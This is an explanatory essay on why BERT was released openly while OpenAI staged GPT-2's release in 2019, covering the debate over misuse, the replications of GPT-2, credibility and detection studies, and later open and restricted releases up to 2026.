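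However, GPT-3 is an imperfect comparison for BERT. Models of its kind cost millions of dollars to train, and the open versions arrived about two years later. BERT led its field when Google released it, and an outsider could retrain the smaller version for hundreds of dollars. RoBERTa is better evidence because it concerns BERT itself, and it supports the same conclusion, since the laboratory that improved most on BERT needed the published method and a great many GPUs.

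### Shared faults

Systems built on the same weights can also fail in the same ways. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University called this homogenisation and warned that a widely used model's defects could pass to everything built on it.

Rogers and colleagues describe such defects in BERT. In one test of coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing, replacing the names changed 85% of BERT's predictions. They also report that BERT relied on stereotypes, predicting that people with Italian-sounding names were Italian even when they were not. A developer who fine-tunes BERT may miss these faults if the test data doesn't expose them.

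Distillation could also pass on stereotypes, since it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, right or wrong. Sanh and colleagues measured DistilBERT's accuracy and speed but did not test it for stereotypes. Training a model from scratch does not guarantee that it will be free of them either. RoBERTa learned partly from the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, so it could have picked up some of the same associations without using BERT's weights.

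### BERT in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 Hugging Face's *BERT community* page listed 41.8 million downloads of the uncased BERT-Base over about a month. This figure measures requests, not the number of people who used BERT. *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub counts every request for certain files, usually the small configuration file, including requests that only ask about the file without fetching it. A single automated system can therefore add to the total repeatedly. Hugging Face sells organisations more detailed logs for their own models, but the public count doesn't show which requests came from people and which came from machines.

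The uncased BERT-Large had 5.55 million downloads, while the version that Google had retrained with whole-word masking had 9,800. The retrained version has the same size and vocabulary and scores higher, so much of BERT's traffic probably comes from old code and familiar defaults, not from people comparing models and choosing the best.

Some of BERT's descendants are still in use. *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) used SciBERT, by then six years old, because it had learned the vocabulary and style of scientific writing. People also keep making new versions, and Hugging Face's *bert base chinese* page lists 284 models fine-tuned from Google's Chinese BERT alone.

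Newer encoders no longer use BERT's original weights. ModernBERT, which Answer.AI, LightOn and their partners released in December 2024, can read 8,192 tokens at once, 16 times BERT's limit. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University released Ettin, a family of matched encoders and decoders trained on the same data. The encoders did better at classification and search, while the decoders did better at writing. The encoders in both projects still learn by filling in hidden words, as BERT did.

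## Why was GPT-2 held back when BERT was not?

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, announced it on 14 February 2019, and at first published the weights of only the smallest. It released the others in order of size over the next nine months, an approach it called staged release. GPT-2's ability to write explains most of the difference in treatment, but not all of it, because OpenAI had openly released its first GPT, which could also write, only eight months earlier.

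### The four releases

| Release in 2019 | Layers | Size first reported | Corrected size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 12 | 117 million | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 24 | 345 million | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 36 | 762 million | 774 million | A report and a standard contract for sharing models |
| November | 48 | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

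Early reports give slightly different sizes for the same models because Radford, Wu and colleagues miscounted the weights in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). OpenAI corrected the numbers in the notes to its *gpt-2* code.

In February OpenAI also withheld the training code and the dataset, 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced the staged release in May, when it also began sharing the two largest models privately with researchers in AI and security. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced.

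### OpenAI's reasons

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI did not expect to keep the method secret, but it hoped that fewer laboratories would reproduce GPT-2 at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision to hold GPT-2 back an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

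OpenAI had little evidence for these fears in February 2019. Jack Clark, then its policy director, conceded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify including each misuse on its list, and had done none on impersonation.

### Was it size or the ability to write?

Size alone can't explain why OpenAI held GPT-2 back. Radford and colleagues described the second-smallest GPT-2 model as equivalent to the largest BERT, and both have 24 layers. The GPT-2 model has 355 million weights and BERT-Large has 340 million, but GPT-2's larger vocabulary is enough to account for the difference. Anyone could download BERT-Large in October 2018, while OpenAI withheld the comparable GPT-2 model until May 2019.

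The two models differ much more in what they can do with an unfinished text. OpenAI gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued: "The scientist named the population, after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn." To write this, GPT-2 calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is therefore

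$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

and GPT-2 learned to estimate exactly these factors in training.

BERT learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, but a blank at the end of a prompt has no words to its right. A programmer can add several blanks there, but has to choose the number in advance, and BERT predicts each one separately. If a story makes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely for two blanks, BERT gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each in the second. A program that picks a word for each blank separately will then write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. GPT-2 avoids this because it picks the first word, such as "New", and then uses it to predict the second.

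The programmer could instead fill one blank at a time and run BERT again after each. That prevents "New Angeles", but BERT still has to extend a text with nothing after it, which its training hardly prepared it to do. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, also notes that encoders produce worse text.

The first GPT was a decoder too, though, and about the same size as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released at once. What OpenAI held back was better writing, and among decoders that did depend on size. One of its tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. The usual score is perplexity,

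$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th correct answer. A perplexity of 35 means that the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 35 equally likely words. The smallest GPT-2 scored 35.1 and the largest 8.6.

OpenAI found that even the largest GPT-2 model produced reasonable samples only about half the time on familiar subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

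Withholding GPT-2 also set back other researchers less than withholding BERT would have. BERT had the best results on the tasks most of them worked on, whereas GPT-2, used without fine-tuning, was far from the best at translation, summarisation or answering questions.

### Two organisations with different outlooks

BERT can also be misused. For example, a government could fine-tune it to find posts to censor. But neither Google's announcement nor the README file that came with the code discusses misuse. That was normal at the time. Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes openly sharing software as "routine and expected" in the field.

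OpenAI had followed the same custom but had warned that it might stop. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It still released the first GPT two months later, so the Charter alone does not explain why it held back GPT-2. According to Clark, staff had become obsessed with GPT-2, and their research on scaling meant they were partly reacting to the larger models that could follow it.

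Clark made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. On this view, holding back GPT-2 was useful practice even if the model was not very dangerous.

Many researchers thought OpenAI held GPT-2 back to get attention. According to a review of 2019 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, machine-learning researchers often saw the decision as hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. OpenAI may well have enjoyed the publicity, but a stunt would not have needed research partnerships with four universities, and OpenAI's Charter shows that its safety concerns were older than GPT-2.

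It is hard to say how much the difference in outlook mattered, because Google had little reason to worry about BERT producing fake text and so did not face the same choice in 2018. A fair comparison would require Google to have decided whether to publish a model of its own that wrote as well as GPT-2.

### The argument over release

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that OpenAI should release GPT-2. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody knows about it. Zhang also thought GPT-2's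 samples were too incoherent to misuse. In one sample, unicorns have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that it is harder to stop trusting text than pictures, because people tell each other almost everything in words. Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, in which a few people fake a wave of public support. Somebody had already done this with comments on net neutrality to the American telecoms regulator, but the fakes were detectable because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Its mistakes, such as giving unicorns extra horns, did little to reduce the risk, because short comments and fake news don't have to be very coherent. Websites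 could verify every user, or people could listen only to those they already trust, but Zelikman thought that either response would spoil much of what makes the internet useful.

Zelikman expected a copy to appear within months whatever OpenAI did, but thought the delay would still give lawmakers a chance to act. So the two disagreed mainly about how quickly people could adapt and what they would lose in doing so, and neither had any data on this.

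Jeremy Howard, one of the creators of ULMFiT, tried to work out who would be kept from using GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated the cost of training it from the first GPT, which had taken eight GPUs a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed 80 GPUs for a month. A rented server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten cost a little over $50,000. He doubled that to allow for trial and error.

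A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay $100,000, but a small organisation defending against it might not be able to. Howard concluded that publishing the model would bring malicious use sooner and that withholding it would leave fewer defences, and he did not know which was worse. His $100,000 estimate is a strong objection to long-term secrecy but a weaker one to a delay of a few months, which he thought useful.

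### Two copies and two decisions

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had used free computing time from Google and spent about 200 hours on the project. He explained his reasons and invited people to change his mind. A long talk with OpenAI staff did not persuade him to withhold the model, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. Leahy, as quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, still stood by most of his original arguments. But he had come to believe that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns, even when those concerns turn out to be wrong, so that they are in the habit of doing so before someone builds a truly dangerous model.

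Leahy's copy was poor. He gave its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109.5 in his *Addendum*, compared with 8.6 for the original. It did worse than even the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He thought somebody might still use it as a shortcut to a better model, but keeping it private prevented little harm, and he described the decision as mostly symbolic.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues adapted the code of another text generator, rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links and trained a full-size model. Its perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most tests. The computing was worth about $50,000, as Howard had predicted, and Google again provided it free. They published the weights, arguing that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this, many others could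 too. They also argued that such models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

OpenAI therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months. It was less successful at limiting who could build one, since by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Clark suspects that the policy backfired, because some people made copies to prove OpenAI wrong. Gokaslan and colleagues said they started their replication because OpenAI had not released the model.

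### What OpenAI learned in nine months

By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to *Release Strategies*, the monitoring covered public forums, and government-backed groups are harder to monitor. Such groups are unlikely to discuss their plans in public. Most people also had no access to the most capable version for nearly all of this period, so the lack of observed misuse is little guide to how they would have used it.

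Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers found GPT-2's articles believable. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI acknowledged in its August update that a person had selected some of the samples. The study therefore measured what a propagandist working with GPT-2 could achieve, which is probably the right thing to measure, rather than the quality of the model's average article.

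In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter, 774-million and full GPT-2 models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That was reasonable, since the 774-million model was already public. But if a laboratory compares each new model only with the one it released before, small increases can add up to a large one.

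Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. The institute produced versions for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism.

Detection was the most discouraging result. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, and it was right about 95% of the time. Suppose that a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are fake, and that the detector makes mistakes equally often on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 49,500 human posts, so the share of flagged posts that are really fake is

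$$\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 49{,}500} \approx 16\%.$$

With 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and people could lower the detector's accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2 first.

The RoBERTa detector also weakens one argument for publishing GPT-2. Cohen had told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own text, but an openly available encoder identified GPT-2's text fairly well. To train it, researchers needed examples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 for each model and setting in May. Researchers needed the weights to study text from fine-tuned versions, which was the harder problem, so Cohen's complaint that secrecy slowed down the defenders is still partly valid.

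Clark wrote in 2024 that everything on OpenAI's list of possible harms had happened, but mostly with much better systems and, so far, with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use had probably been producing low-grade web pages for money, which was not on the list. He also estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen to about $250, so no laboratory could have kept the technology scarce for long.

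### Who followed OpenAI's example

Several laboratories followed OpenAI's example in 2019 and withheld their larger models. The Allen Institute for AI, which had freely released ELMo's weights a year earlier, built a news-writing model called Grover with the University of Washington and at first kept its large versions private. Hugging Face published a chat demonstration based on GPT-2 but chose not to release the large model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, noting that OpenAI and the Grover team had already released models of that size.

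Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised GPT-2's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought the gradual release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but could set a useful precedent. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the gradual release mainly to provide a full test case.

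AI developers have since used both open and restricted release. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and offered the model through an online interface, so it could cut off customers who misused it, which would be impossible if they had downloaded the weights. In August 2025 it released open weights again with gpt-oss, a pair of text-writing models under the same Apache licence as BERT. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic had stronger grounds for this than OpenAI had for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general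 use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.
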